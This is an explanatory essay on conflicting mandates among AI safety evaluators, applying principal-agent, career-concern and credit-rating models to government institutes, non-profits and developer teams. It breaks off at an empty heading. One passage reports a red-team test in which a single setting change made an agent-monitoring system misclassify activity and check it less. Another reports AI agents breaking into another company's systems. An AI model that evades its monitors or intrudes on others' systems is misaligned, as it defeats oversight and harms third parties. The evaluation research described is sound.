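# Conflicting Mandates in AI Safety Evaluation: Commercial and Safety Roles in Evaluators and Auditors

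## What a conflicting mandate is, and who evaluates AI systems

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute, which tested AI systems for dangers, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed CAISI to test commercial systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also to "enhance U.S. innovation" and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. CAISI therefore had to look for faults in AI products while also helping the companies that make them.

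A body in that position has a conflicting mandate. A mandate is the set of goals that a law, charter or contract gives an organisation, and it conflicts when a decision that serves one goal sets back another. The problem has long existed in the oversight of aircraft, company accounts and credit. It matters for AI because the companies that build AI systems keep most of the technical detail to themselves, often for good security or commercial reasons. Buyers, insurers and legislators therefore depend on testers to find out whether a system can deceive its users, or help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. How much they can conclude from a favourable result depends partly on the tester's other goals.

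A conflict of mandate differs from a conflict of interest in the everyday sense, where an official has a personal stake such as shares in the firm. An agency with a conflicting mandate has to trade safety against growth even if none of its employees has such a stake. This can lead to capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, but a body can have a conflicting mandate for years without being captured.

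Two goals do not always conflict, either. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, gave the view of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name, and that innovation and security belong together. Carvao (2025) found the department's language "somewhat contradictory", because the department promised both to hold firms to national security standards and not to limit them by such standards. Each reading fits some decisions. When a tester finds a security hole early enough for the developer to close it, both safety and sales benefit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to cases where developers fixed problems that CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had found before release. The goals conflict when the results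 are ambiguous, the release date is close and another month of testing would cost the developer a month of revenue.

### Where the second goal comes from

Sometimes a government creates the conflict by giving an evaluator a promotional duty, which is a duty to help an industry grow or its products spread. CAISI has one by order of the Commerce Secretary. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, had concentrated on defining the risks of AI systems and on guidance for reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The department has since renamed the centre again, as CAISSI, and *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists almost the same duties. This kind of conflict is at least public, because anyone can read the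 list. It can exist without any payment from industry, and a minister can change the balance between the goals without passing a law.

Conflicting mandates can also arise when an evaluator earns income from the firm it evaluates. In a developer-pays model, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator, and the evaluator wants to be chosen again. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. The evaluator may also earn more from other work for the developer than from the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues note that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting,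 so the auditor was checking work it had helped to design.

Needing access to a developer's systems can give an evaluator a conflict of interest, just as payment can. An evaluator that refuses all fees still needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased system, and Brundage and colleagues count this dependence on goodwill as a potential conflict in itself. There are few leading developers, so an evaluator that offends one of them loses a large part of what it could study.

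The last source of conflict is ownership or employment by the developer. A company's safety team knows the system best but works for managers who are also pursuing capability, speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of their tests or to sign off early. They compare this to aviation, where Boeing employees represented the US Federal Aviation Administration in certifying the company's own aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The surveys did not measure how many certification decisions changed because of this pressure.

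A single evaluator can have several of these conflicts at once. CAISI has a promotional duty, and because it tests under voluntary agreements, it also needs developers' goodwill, as non-profit evaluators do. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access like an employee's, may be paid by the company and eat in its canteen. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, calls that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

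### How a cost on delay moves the alarm

Kalkar and colleagues warn that financial ties and prior commitments can influence what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, even when nobody intends it. A second goal can also change an expert's decision even if the expert reads the evidence without bias, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose that 100 systems out of 1,000 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The evaluator has a test that separates them imperfectly:

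| Test score | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Chance that a system with this score is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| Middle | 30 | 150 | 16.7% |
| High | 60 | 30 | 66.7% |

The evaluator must decide at which score to raise an alarm, meaning a recommendation to hold back the release. Let *L* be the cost of staying silent about a dangerous system, *c* the cost of a false alarm about a safe one, and *p* the chance that the system is dangerous. Silence has an expected cost of *pL* and an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. The evaluator should raise the alarm when

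*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

An evaluator with only a safety goal still wants to avoid false alarms, because they waste its staff's time and damage its credibility. If *L* is 90 and *c* is 10, the threshold is 10 / 100, or 10%, and both middle and high scores set off the alarm. The evaluator then catches 90 of the 100 dangerous systems and needlessly holds up 180 safe ones.

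Suppose the same evaluator also has a second goal, speed to market, and adds a penalty of 20 for each safe product it delays. The penalty for a false alarm rises to 30, and the threshold rises to 30 / 120, or 25%. A middle score no longer sets off the alarm, although the scores are unchanged and honestly reported. False alarms fall from 180 to 30, and missed dangers rise from 10 to 40.

The second evaluator may still be right. Holding up 150 more safe products is a loss if the products are useful, and if the public also puts the loss from each such delay at 20, then 25% is the right threshold for the public. The stricter 10% threshold would then produce a total loss of 6,300, compared with 4,500 under the 25% threshold. An objection to the mixed mandate therefore has to be more specific. It could be that the evaluator gives delay more weight than the public would, as a company does when it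 counts its own lost sales in full and the harm to outsiders only in part. It could also be that people who rely on the result do not know which weight the evaluator used. A system that has passed without an alarm has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous under the 10% threshold and a 4.4% chance under the 25% threshold, but the public announcement would be the same.

Goals other than commerce can push the threshold the other way. Suppose an evaluator cares so little about false alarms that *c* falls to 1, perhaps because it earns a bonus for each fault it finds or because its staff already believe that AI systems are dangerous. The threshold then drops to about 1.1%, so even a low score triggers an alarm and the test no longer distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to receive no payment tied to a favourable result and no extra payment for finding more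 failures.

One fix is for the evaluator to publish the probability and let somebody else set the threshold. Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to this, in which findings are evidence and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them. The evaluator would no longer make the final decision, but would still choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push the system before concluding that it lacks an ability, and when to stop. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers seldom get more than a few weeks and often get days. The evaluator must also decide whether another week of testing is worth the delay, and readers can't tell from the published probability whether anyone asked for more time.

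### Who evaluates AI systems

Four activities are easy to run together, and they give an evaluator different amounts of power:

- Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it.
- An audit is a systematic examination of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion on which others rely.
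- Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, an organisation or a person meets a published standard.
- Regulation is the making and enforcing of binding rules by a public authority, which may use the results of the other three.

Most outside scrutiny of AI systems today is evaluation rather than auditing. Brundage and colleagues want full audits of the leading developers, based on deep access to confidential information. In January 2026 they wrote that such audits did not yet exist, although they counted a few early reviews of company risk reports as first examples. Kalkar and colleagues argue that different parties should carry out these activities, so that no party applies rules it set or polices its own work in applying them.

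The table below sorts evaluators by their usual arrangements. METR and Transluce are non-profit research groups that test advanced models. Irregular is a company that tests the cybersecurity capabilities of AI systems. Accenture, a large consultancy, entered the field in September 2026 through a partnership with the developer Anthropic.

| Kind of evaluator | Examples | Who pays | Who sets the goals | Who can stop publication |
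|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The developer | The developer's management | The developer |
| Government institute | CAISI, UK AISI | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators | The government; the developer may have a say over confidential material |
| Non-profit | METR, Transluce | Donors, in some cases developers | The group's own board and charter | The developer, if it attached conditions to access |
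| For-profit tester | Irregular | Usually the developer, as client | The firm's owners and the client's contract | The client, as far as the contract allows |
| Consultancy | Accenture | The developer, as client | The firm's owners and the client's contract | The client, as far as the contract allows |

The last column is the hardest for outsiders to fill in, because developers usually admit testers under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Some developers do not name their testers; Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without saying who made them. Publicly funded evaluators do not always publish their work either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that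 the renamed American centre, which has $10 million a year, had stopped making its research public, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

An evaluator can avoid the developer's control over publication by testing only the version of a product that anyone can buy. Most outside evaluators work this way, some by choice and many because they haven't been offered more access. They cannot examine systems that the company uses only internally, the model's training or the safeguards around it. So the developer's own team has the most access and the least freedom to speak, and outsiders with public accounts are at the opposite extreme. In most arrangements between the two, evaluators try to gain some access without giving up too much freedom.

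### Why most of the evidence comes from other industries

A direct test of how a second goal affects AI evaluators would compare many evaluators with different mandates and then check which had been right. Neither step is possible yet. Evaluators are few, and their contracts are mostly secret. No standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reported in September 2026, so there is no agreed way to score one. When a system passes its tests and does no visible harm, the evaluator may have been right or just lucky. Compulsory audits would eventually produce comparable cases, but the annual outside audits that Illinois law requires of large developers do not start until 2028.

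Conflicting mandates are easier to study in older industries, where a second instrument can check a pollution reading and a bankruptcy can expose false accounts. Economists have built formal models of what happens when one agency has several goals, and of when it is better to separate the tester from the maker. Researchers have run experiments that change who chooses and pays an inspector, and have compared the performance of government agencies that have one goal with that of agencies that have many. Historians and official inquiries have documented agencies that both promoted and policed the same industry. The record of AI evaluators is short, and mostly consists of their stated duties, their funding and a few disputes over access and publication.

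How far the older evidence applies to AI depends on the mechanism. An inspector's wish for the next contract, or an agency's wish to please its minister, should work much the same way whatever the product is. Working conditions differ more. A factory inspector generally has a fixed procedure and a legal right to enter, whereas most AI evaluators work by invitation and have to devise part of the method themselves. That leaves them more room for judgement, and in the example above the second goal made the difference in the middle scores, which depend on judgement. One might therefore expect the effect in AI to be at least as large as elsewhere. But many people enter AI evaluation because they worry about the technology, and they may resist commercial pressure better than an ordinary contractor would. Nobody has measured which of these tendencies is stronger.

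## Theory: what happens when one agency is given several goals

The evaluator in the invented example above had finished its test and only had to choose when to raise the alarm. Most of an agency's choices come earlier, when it divides its staff's time between looking for dangers and serving its other goals. Economists study this division with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) and cannot see everything the agent does. For a public evaluator, the principal is the legislature or a minister and the agent is the agency. Most of these models describe firms and workers, so their results apply to an agency only as far as its managers respond to rewards such as a larger budget, a wider remit or a better next job.

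### A reward for the measurable task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would then neglect curiosity, creative thinking and whatever else the tests left out. A safety agency with a promotional duty has much the same problem. A minister can count the results of promotion, such as products launched and days saved on a review, but nobody can count the accidents that safety work prevents.

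Call safety task 1 and promotion task 2. The agency chooses how much effort to put into each, and the principal sees neither amount. The principal does see a score for promotion, which equals the effort on promotion plus random noise. It gives the agency a fixed sum and, on top of that, a reward for each point of the score. The best size for the reward depends on the following quantities:

- *a*₂ is the reward per point of measured promotion.
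- *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the marginal values of the two tasks, meaning what the principal gains from one more unit of effort on safety or on promotion.
- *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are second derivatives of the agency's cost of effort. They measure how quickly another unit of a task becomes more burdensome as the agency does more of that task.
- *C*₁₂ is the cross derivative, which measures how much more burdensome one task becomes when the agency does more of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for the same staff and negative if work on one makes the other easier.
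- *r* is the agency's aversion to risk.
- *s*² is the variance of the noise in the promotion score.

The model also relies on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people enjoy working up to a point, so the agency does some safety work even though it earns nothing for it. If the agency did no safety work without a reward, promotion would have none to displace, and the formula below would not apply.

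The agency adds promotion effort until the next unit would cost it as much as the reward *a*₂. It adds safety effort until the next unit would become a burden. Now suppose that the principal raises the reward slightly. Promotion effort rises, by 1 / (*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂² / *C*₁₁) for each unit of reward. If the tasks compete, safety effort falls by *C*₁₂ / *C*₁₁ for each unit of promotion gained, so the principal's net gain per unit of promotion is *B*₂ − *B*₁ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₁₁. Against this stand the cost of the agency's extra effort and the cost of risk, because a larger reward makes the agency's income depend more on luck. The gain and the costs balance at

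*a*₂ = (*B*₂ − *B*₁ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₁₁) / (1 + *r* × *s*² × (*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂² / *C*₁₁)).

Set *C*₁₁ = *C*₂₂ = 1, *r* × *s*² = 1 and *B*₂ = 1. The best reward for promotion is then:

| Value of safety effort (*B*₁) | Link between the tasks (*C*₁₂) | Best reward for promotion (*a*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 (the tasks help each other) | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 (no link) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 (the tasks compete) | 0.29 |
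| 3 | 0.5 (the tasks compete) | −0.29 |

When *C*₁₂ is 0.5, each extra unit of promotion displaces half a unit of safety work. If safety and promotion are worth the same, this halves the gain from promotion, and the best reward for it falls from 0.50 to 0.29. If safety is worth three times as much, the principal loses 1.5 for every 1 it gains and should penalise promotion. In that case, a legislature that overlooked the link and kept the reward at 0.50 would do worse than one that offered no reward. The best reward is zero when safety is worth exactly twice as much as promotion.

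A penalty for promotion would be odd in a budget, and it might not work. An agency that can freely lower its own score would do so to avoid the penalty, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best reward is then zero, even if the score is perfectly accurate. A more accurate promotion score therefore doesn't solve the problem. With no noise, the last row of the table would be −0.50.

The formula contains a cross term for the agency's costs but none for the benefits. When the US institute changed its name, an advocacy group claimed that safety and innovation belong together. Safe products may well sell better, but that is a link between benefits, so it does not change the best reward. The best reward rises only if safety work also makes promotional work easier for the staff. Finding a security hole early might do that if the same tests serve as sales material, but another month of testing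 before a release probably would not.

Speed can also be harder to measure than safety. A crash is easy to see, but the patients who would have benefited from a delayed medicine are hard to identify. An agency that answers mainly for visible disasters could therefore neglect speed for the same reason that others neglect safety. Predicting which goal an agency will neglect requires knowing which failures its principal would notice.

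### Flat budgets and outside work

In an extreme version of the model, the agency finds safety work and promotion equally tiring and cares only about its total hours. Any reward for promotion then pulls all of its effort away from safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task (here, safety), the best contract pays a fixed sum with no performance rewards, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. An agent on fixed pay has no reason to prefer either task, so it is willing to divide its hours as the principal asks.

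They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays infuriate homeowners. A builder with a bonus for speed would skimp on care and courtesy, which cannot be measured in the contract. Bonuses for speed are common in commercial construction, where the buyer can specify and check quality.

So one agency can serve two goals if its funding doesn't depend on the goal that is easier to measure. This is harder to arrange for a public evaluator than for a builder. A minister can set a fixed budget but can't stop companies from complaining about delays or hiring officials who were helpful. The complaints and job offers also give officials reasons to promote the industry, even though the minister did not choose those incentives.

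Another answer is to forbid the competing activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse an employer who can ban an employee's private business but cannot limit the hours spent on it. The harder it is to measure the main job, the more private business the employer should ban. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies in the same way, as a sensible substitute for rewards that nobody can set accurately. In one of their examples, the employer bans the more valuable of two sidelines because it attracts too much of the employee's time. By the same logic, a promotional duty could be worth performing and still not belong in a safety agency.

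### Which tasks to put together

Holmstrom and Milgrom then let the principal divide many small tasks between two identical agents. Each task should have only one responsible agent, because sharing responsibility would expose both agents to random errors in measuring performance. One agent should take the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should take the rest. The principal can then give the second agent strong incentives without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks, since the first agent does those. The first agent gets weaker incentives and a lighter workload.

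They rank tasks by what they call an information coefficient. It is the variance of the noise in a task's score, divided by the square of the score's response to effort and by the effort the task requires. A high value means the score reveals little about the work.

The rule groups tasks by how easily they can be measured, and only indirectly by the goal they serve. Searching a new system for unknown dangers is hard to measure, so it would go to the agency with a flat budget. Checking whether a developer filed a report on time also serves safety, but filed reports are easy to count, so this task could be grouped with other easily measured work.

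Holmstrom and Milgrom call their model a first pass and list its omissions. It assumes that tasks can be divided freely among workers, but a factory cannot make one worker responsible for producing quickly and another for producing well. Similarly, in AI evaluation, a government can move trade missions to another department, but it cannot assign a test's speed and thoroughness to different people, because both depend on how the same staff spend the same weeks. The model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier and assumes that errors in measuring different tasks are unrelated.

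Corts (2007) showed that making a team jointly accountable can work better than giving each worker sole responsibility, even when the manager has a separate measure for each worker. Joint accountability exposes each worker to more risk, but it gives the manager a richer set of measures, which makes workers less likely to neglect some tasks.

### Careers and clear missions

Few officials receive a bonus for each danger they find, but many care about their reputation because it affects their promotion and their next job. In a model by Dewatripont and colleagues, observers estimate an official's ability from past performance and reward the official accordingly. Officials therefore have a reason to work hard, because effort improves the performance that observers see.

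In a companion paper, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, applied this model to government agencies and found that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives. A simple calculation shows one way in which this can happen. Suppose that an official has one mission, that the result equals talent plus effort plus luck, and that talent and luck vary equally across officials. Observers will attribute half of any unexpected success to talent, so an extra unit of effort raises the official's reputation by 1/2. Now give the official two missions, each with its own result. Observers have two readings of the same talent and rely less on each. An extra unit of effort on one mission raises the official's reputation by only 1/3. (If the same effort improved both results, it would raise reputation by 2/3, which is one more reason why complementary goals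 cause less trouble.)

Dewatripont and colleagues found that the loss is greater when missions are fuzzy, meaning that outsiders don't know which mission the agency is pursuing. If an institute reports few dangers, outsiders can't tell whether its testers lack skill, the systems are safe or the staff spent the year helping exporters. A bad result is then weak evidence about officials' talent, so they have less to fear from one. In the model, agencies with several missions also receive less autonomy. Specialised officials have stronger incentives, and professional training can give an agency a sense of mission. People work harder at a mission they share, whether or not the public would have chosen it.

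Giving outsiders more information does not always help. Nikolova (2004), in *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions*, worked out when an official with two tasks will concentrate on one, and showed that more precise information can distort the official's effort and harm the principal. Publishing exact review times while leaving the quality of the reviews obscure could plausibly have that effect.

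### Opposed advocates

An agency that serves only the public interest might still do badly if its job is to find the arguments on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) starts from this idea. In the paper, the decision-maker can see which decision results from the evidence but can't easily verify how hard anyone searched for it, so rewards have to depend on the decision.

Suppose the default for a new AI system is a limited release. The government would block the system if an official found only evidence of danger, and allow a wide release if the official found only evidence of safety. If the official found both or neither, the default would stand. A search for either kind of evidence has a 60% chance of success. An official who earns a bonus for changing the decision therefore has a 60% chance of the bonus after one search, but only a 48% chance after both, because two successes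 leave the default in place. The second search takes effort and lowers the expected bonus, so the official stops after the first. A bonus for keeping the default is no better, since the official can secure it by not searching.

Hiring two advocates solves this problem. One earns a fee if the government blocks the system, and the other earns a fee if the government releases it widely. When both search, each has a 24% chance of earning the fee, while an advocate who doesn't search has no chance, so a large enough fee will make both search. If each search has only a 20% chance of finding evidence, a large enough bonus can persuade one official to do both searches, but the expected payment is about a third higher than for two advocates.

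The design works only if the judge belongs to neither side and advocates cannot easily hide evidence. Someone whose fee depends on a wide release has a reason to hide a bad result. If the design meets both conditions, partiality can be an advantage. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that experts who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, and that the decision-maker prefers a system of partisan advocates to the alternatives. A body that promotes AI would be harmless in such a system as long as another body had the job of finding the dangers and neither made the final decision.

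### Two inspectors for one goal

The models so far assume that nobody bribes the agent. *Separation of regulators against collusive behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) dropped that assumption and showed that a government can protect itself against capture by splitting the job of monitoring a firm among several regulators.

Suppose, for example, that a developer earns 10 if its inspectors report no flaw, 4 if they report one and 0 if they report two. If it has one flaw and one inspector, who knows everything about the product, the inspector's silence is worth 6 to the developer, so the government must offer the inspector at least 6 to report honestly. Now suppose that two inspectors each examine half of the product and neither knows what the other has found. Silence about a flaw is still worth 6 if the other half is clean, but only 4 if the other inspector reports a flaw there. An inspector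 who wants to be sure that the developer will accept a corrupt offer can therefore ask for no more than 4, so a reward of 4 is enough to keep each inspector honest.

Laffont and Martimort find the benefit only when regulators make safe offers of this kind, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. In the example, the benefit would also vanish if the inspectors shared information and bargained together. The "bribe" could be cash, the next contract or a job. But the model is about dividing the monitoring of a firm, not separating safety from promotion, so it supports having two safety testers more directly than it supports removing a promotional duty from one tester.

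Dividing regulation between agencies also has drawbacks. In the model in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999), having two regulators reduces the profit a firm makes from knowing its own business better than they do, but it also reduces economic efficiency. Martimort explains that governments might accept this trade-off because they have limited ability to commit to a policy in advance.

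### Federal agencies as agents

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the multitask theory to the US federal government, where nearly every agency has several goals. The Food and Drug Administration must keep unsafe drugs off the market and also review new drugs quickly. The National Park Service must protect Yosemite Valley from air pollution and also give access to the millions of people who want to drive there. Biber predicts that an agency will do too little for a hard-to-measure goal when that goal conflicts with one that is easier to measure. His main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber ahead of its other duties.

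Biber argues that agencies can neglect goals that are hard to measure without capture or laziness, even when their officials want exactly what Congress wants. Congress can't be sure that they do, so it monitors them and rewards what it can observe, which leads officials to put more effort into the measurable goals. This view is more pessimistic than the formula above. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal foresees the problem and cuts the reward for the measurable task, whereas Biber's Congress leaves agencies with a standing incentive to neglect the other one. Which view better fits a given evaluator depends on whether its minister refrains from praising speed.

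An agency could address this by inventing a measure for the neglected goal, but Biber doubts that many will. Some goals are technically hard to measure, such as the condition of a rare and elusive endangered species, and others depend on values that no objective measure can capture. Old habits and the staff's professional outlook are also obstacles. AI evaluators have more reason than most to try, because there is no agreed way yet to measure how rigorous an audit is.

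Biber acknowledges that the application has weak points. Congress can summon an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, cut the agency's budget or narrow its jurisdiction, but these are less precise incentives than a sales commission, and they take up legislators' time. He also treats Congress as the only principal, although presidents and the public make their own demands of the same agency. The remedies he compares include splitting an agency and having a second agency police it, and he finds a drawback in each.

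### When combining the goals is better

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a doctoral thesis on US regulators, argues that a government should not always separate conflicting goals, although he finds that regulators with additional functions perform worse on average. The tasks that serve two conflicting goals can still depend on each other. Splitting the agency then removes the conflict but makes those tasks harder to coordinate.

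In Carrigan's formal model, a politician must assign two functions, one regulatory and one not, to either one agency or two. Each goal may succeed or fail, and the politician compares the expected payoffs of the two designs. Goal ambiguity, meaning doubt within the agency about which goal comes first, counts against combining the functions, while a need for coordination counts in favour. The result also depends on the politician's preferences and on external shocks.

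An example with invented numbers (much simpler than Carrigan's model) shows how either a combined agency or two separate ones could do better. Suppose success on safety is worth 3 and success on promotion is worth 1. A combined agency favours promotion, the measurable goal, so it succeeds on safety 50% of the time and on promotion 80%, for an expected value of 2.3. If the tasks have little to do with each other, two separate agencies might each succeed 65% of the time, for a value of 2.6. If each agency needs information that the other holds, their success rates might fall to 50%, for a value of 2.0, and the combined agency does better despite its bias. The two designs have equal value when the separate agencies each succeed 57.5% of the time.

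One of Carrigan's examples is the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates and supervises banks. After the financial crisis, Congress considered taking supervision away from it. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, defended keeping the two roles together. Supporters argued that contact with banks gave the central bank data for setting monetary policy and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics feared that it would bend monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own failures as their supervisor. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve and added a vice chairman to oversee it. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau with that single purpose, though the bureau was formally part of the Federal Reserve.

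Such compromises have limits. Carrigan, who also studied the former US offshore drilling regulator, found that separating an agency's divisions reduces ambiguity but makes it harder to benefit from close contact between them. Sharing an organisation does not guarantee coordination either. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) showed that when attention is scarce, the best organisation continuously coordinates only a few tasks, which are done better as a result, and lets the others follow a fixed plan. If safety is not one of those few, the combined agency still has conflicting goals, and safety gains little from the combination.

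The quality of leadership matters as well. Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* compares centralised and divided decision-making by fallible people. If governments picked decision-makers at random, centralisation would produce the same average result, but results would vary more. If they can pick one person well, centralisation has the advantage.

### Conditions that favour each design

| Design | Does better when |
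|---|---|
| One agency with both goals and a flat budget | Staff do safety work without a special reward, and outsiders can't reward promotion |
| One agency with both goals and a reward for promotion | Work on promotion makes safety work easier, or at least does not displace it |
| Two agencies with one goal each | One goal is much harder to measure than the other, and the tasks separate cleanly |
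| Opposed advocates and a neutral judge | Rewards have to depend on decisions, and neither side can easily hide evidence |
| Several inspectors for the same goal | Developers might buy an inspector's silence, and the inspectors don't bargain together |

The need for coordination can outweigh the case for splitting duties between two agencies, and some pairs of duties need more coordination than others. A body that tests AI systems and also writes technical standards for them uses much of the same knowledge in both jobs, and would lose some of it in a split. Testing and export promotion share much less knowledge. Carrigan's argument therefore gives a government a better reason to keep testing with standards writing than with export promotion, even if one statute creates all three duties.

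## Theory: should evaluators be separate from developers?

Even if a government moves export promotion out of its testing agency, it must still decide how close the testers should be to the companies they test. Private evaluators, which never had a promotional duty, face the same choice. Those who favour distance mostly argue that a developer can influence an evaluator's judgement or report, while those who favour closeness mostly argue that it lets evaluators find out more.

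### Self-review

People tend to judge their own work kindly. An engineer who has spent months on a safeguard knows why it ought to work, and will probably test it against the failures she already had in mind. This can happen even when she is honest, so telling staff to be honest won't solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has turned out in other industries.

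Outside evaluators can miss flaws that take inside knowledge to find, as a test at Anthropic in March 2026 suggests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. It also noted that changing a single setting would make the system misclassify the agents' activity, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider testing from a distance would probably have missed it.

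A company could also get a fresh review from a second internal team, and it has a reason to do so because failures are expensive. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. But self-interest protects outsiders less well than it protects the company, because the company counts only part of the harm to them. The second team would also still answer to the same managers as the developers.

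### Control of bad news

An evaluation finding protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A developer that influences the scope, timing and publication of a test can therefore weaken a finding without changing any measurements. It can leave an awkward question out of the contract, or schedule the test so late that the report arrives after the release. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as one possible protection for developers, which could let a company withdraw from an evaluation before anyone publishes the findings.

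But developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold a report. A description of how to get past a company's monitoring would help an attacker. A court can also order a company to hand over a report, as a US federal court did with a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid such legal risks by refusing them. A rule that evaluators must publish everything could therefore leave them with fewer invitations and less to publish.

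As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer remove a narrowly defined class of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removals affect the conclusions.

### When a lenient rating pays

A developer that cannot change an evaluator's report may still be able to choose the evaluator. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this problem for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to default. A bond's issuer typically pays the agency only if the rating is published. In 2008 the president of Moody's acknowledged that issuers often shopped around, and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired.

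With one agency, the model works as follows:

1. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *d*.
2. The agency posts its fee, *f*, and then runs a test that gives the right answer with probability *e*.
3. The agency shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer buys it only if it is favourable, because an unfavourable rating would lower the price of the investment.
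4. Investors see the rating, if there is one. Trusting investors take it at face value, while sophisticated investors allow for the agency's incentives.
5. If the investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency hid a bad test result. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses its future profits, *R*.

Suppose that the test result is bad. An honest agency earns no fee but keeps its future profits. An agency that gives a favourable rating anyway earns *f*, and investors catch it if the investment really is bad (probability *e*) and then defaults (probability *d*). Inflating the rating therefore pays when

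*f* > *e* × *d* × *R*.

The fee depends on how many investors are trusting. Suppose that without a rating, 100 investors would each buy one unit at a price of 3, which earns the issuer 300. With a favourable rating, each trusting investor buys two units at 2.50, but sophisticated investors buy nothing because they know that the agency rates everything favourably. If 80 investors are trusting, the issuer earns 400, so it will pay up to 100 for the rating. If 60 are trusting, it earns 300, the same as without a rating, so it will pay nothing.

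The same condition applies to an AI evaluator that a developer pays only for a favourable report. Suppose the evaluator's test has found a danger and is right 80% of the time, and a dangerous system has a 25% chance of causing a visible accident. The chance of exposure is then 20%. The table starts from this case and changes one quantity at a time. Amounts of money are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Fee now | Chance of exposure | Future profits | Expected loss from leniency | More profitable report |
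|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | Honest |
| Accidents become rarer (*d* = 10%) | 1 | 8% | 8 | 0.64 | Lenient |
| The client is larger | 2 | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | Lenient |
| The evaluator expects less future work | 1 | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | Lenient |
| The test improves (*e* = 95%) | 1 | 24% | 8 | 1.9 | Honest |

Reputation protects readers best when accidents are frequent enough to expose a bad evaluator. In a boom, defaults are rare and more investors are trusting, so Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings. They cite research that found the quality of ratings on mortgage securities declined as new issues rose sharply between 2005 and mid-2007. In their model, a better test makes exposure more likely, but it also makes a favourable rating more valuable to trusting investors, which raises the fee.

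The assumption about exposure is optimistic. Bolton and colleagues call it "somewhat extreme" to assume that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied. In AI, an accident may not be traceable to the danger the evaluator saw, and outsiders may never learn what the test found. If outsiders discovered the truth only half of the time, the expected loss in the starting case would fall to 0.8, and leniency would be profitable.

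### Why a second rater can make things worse

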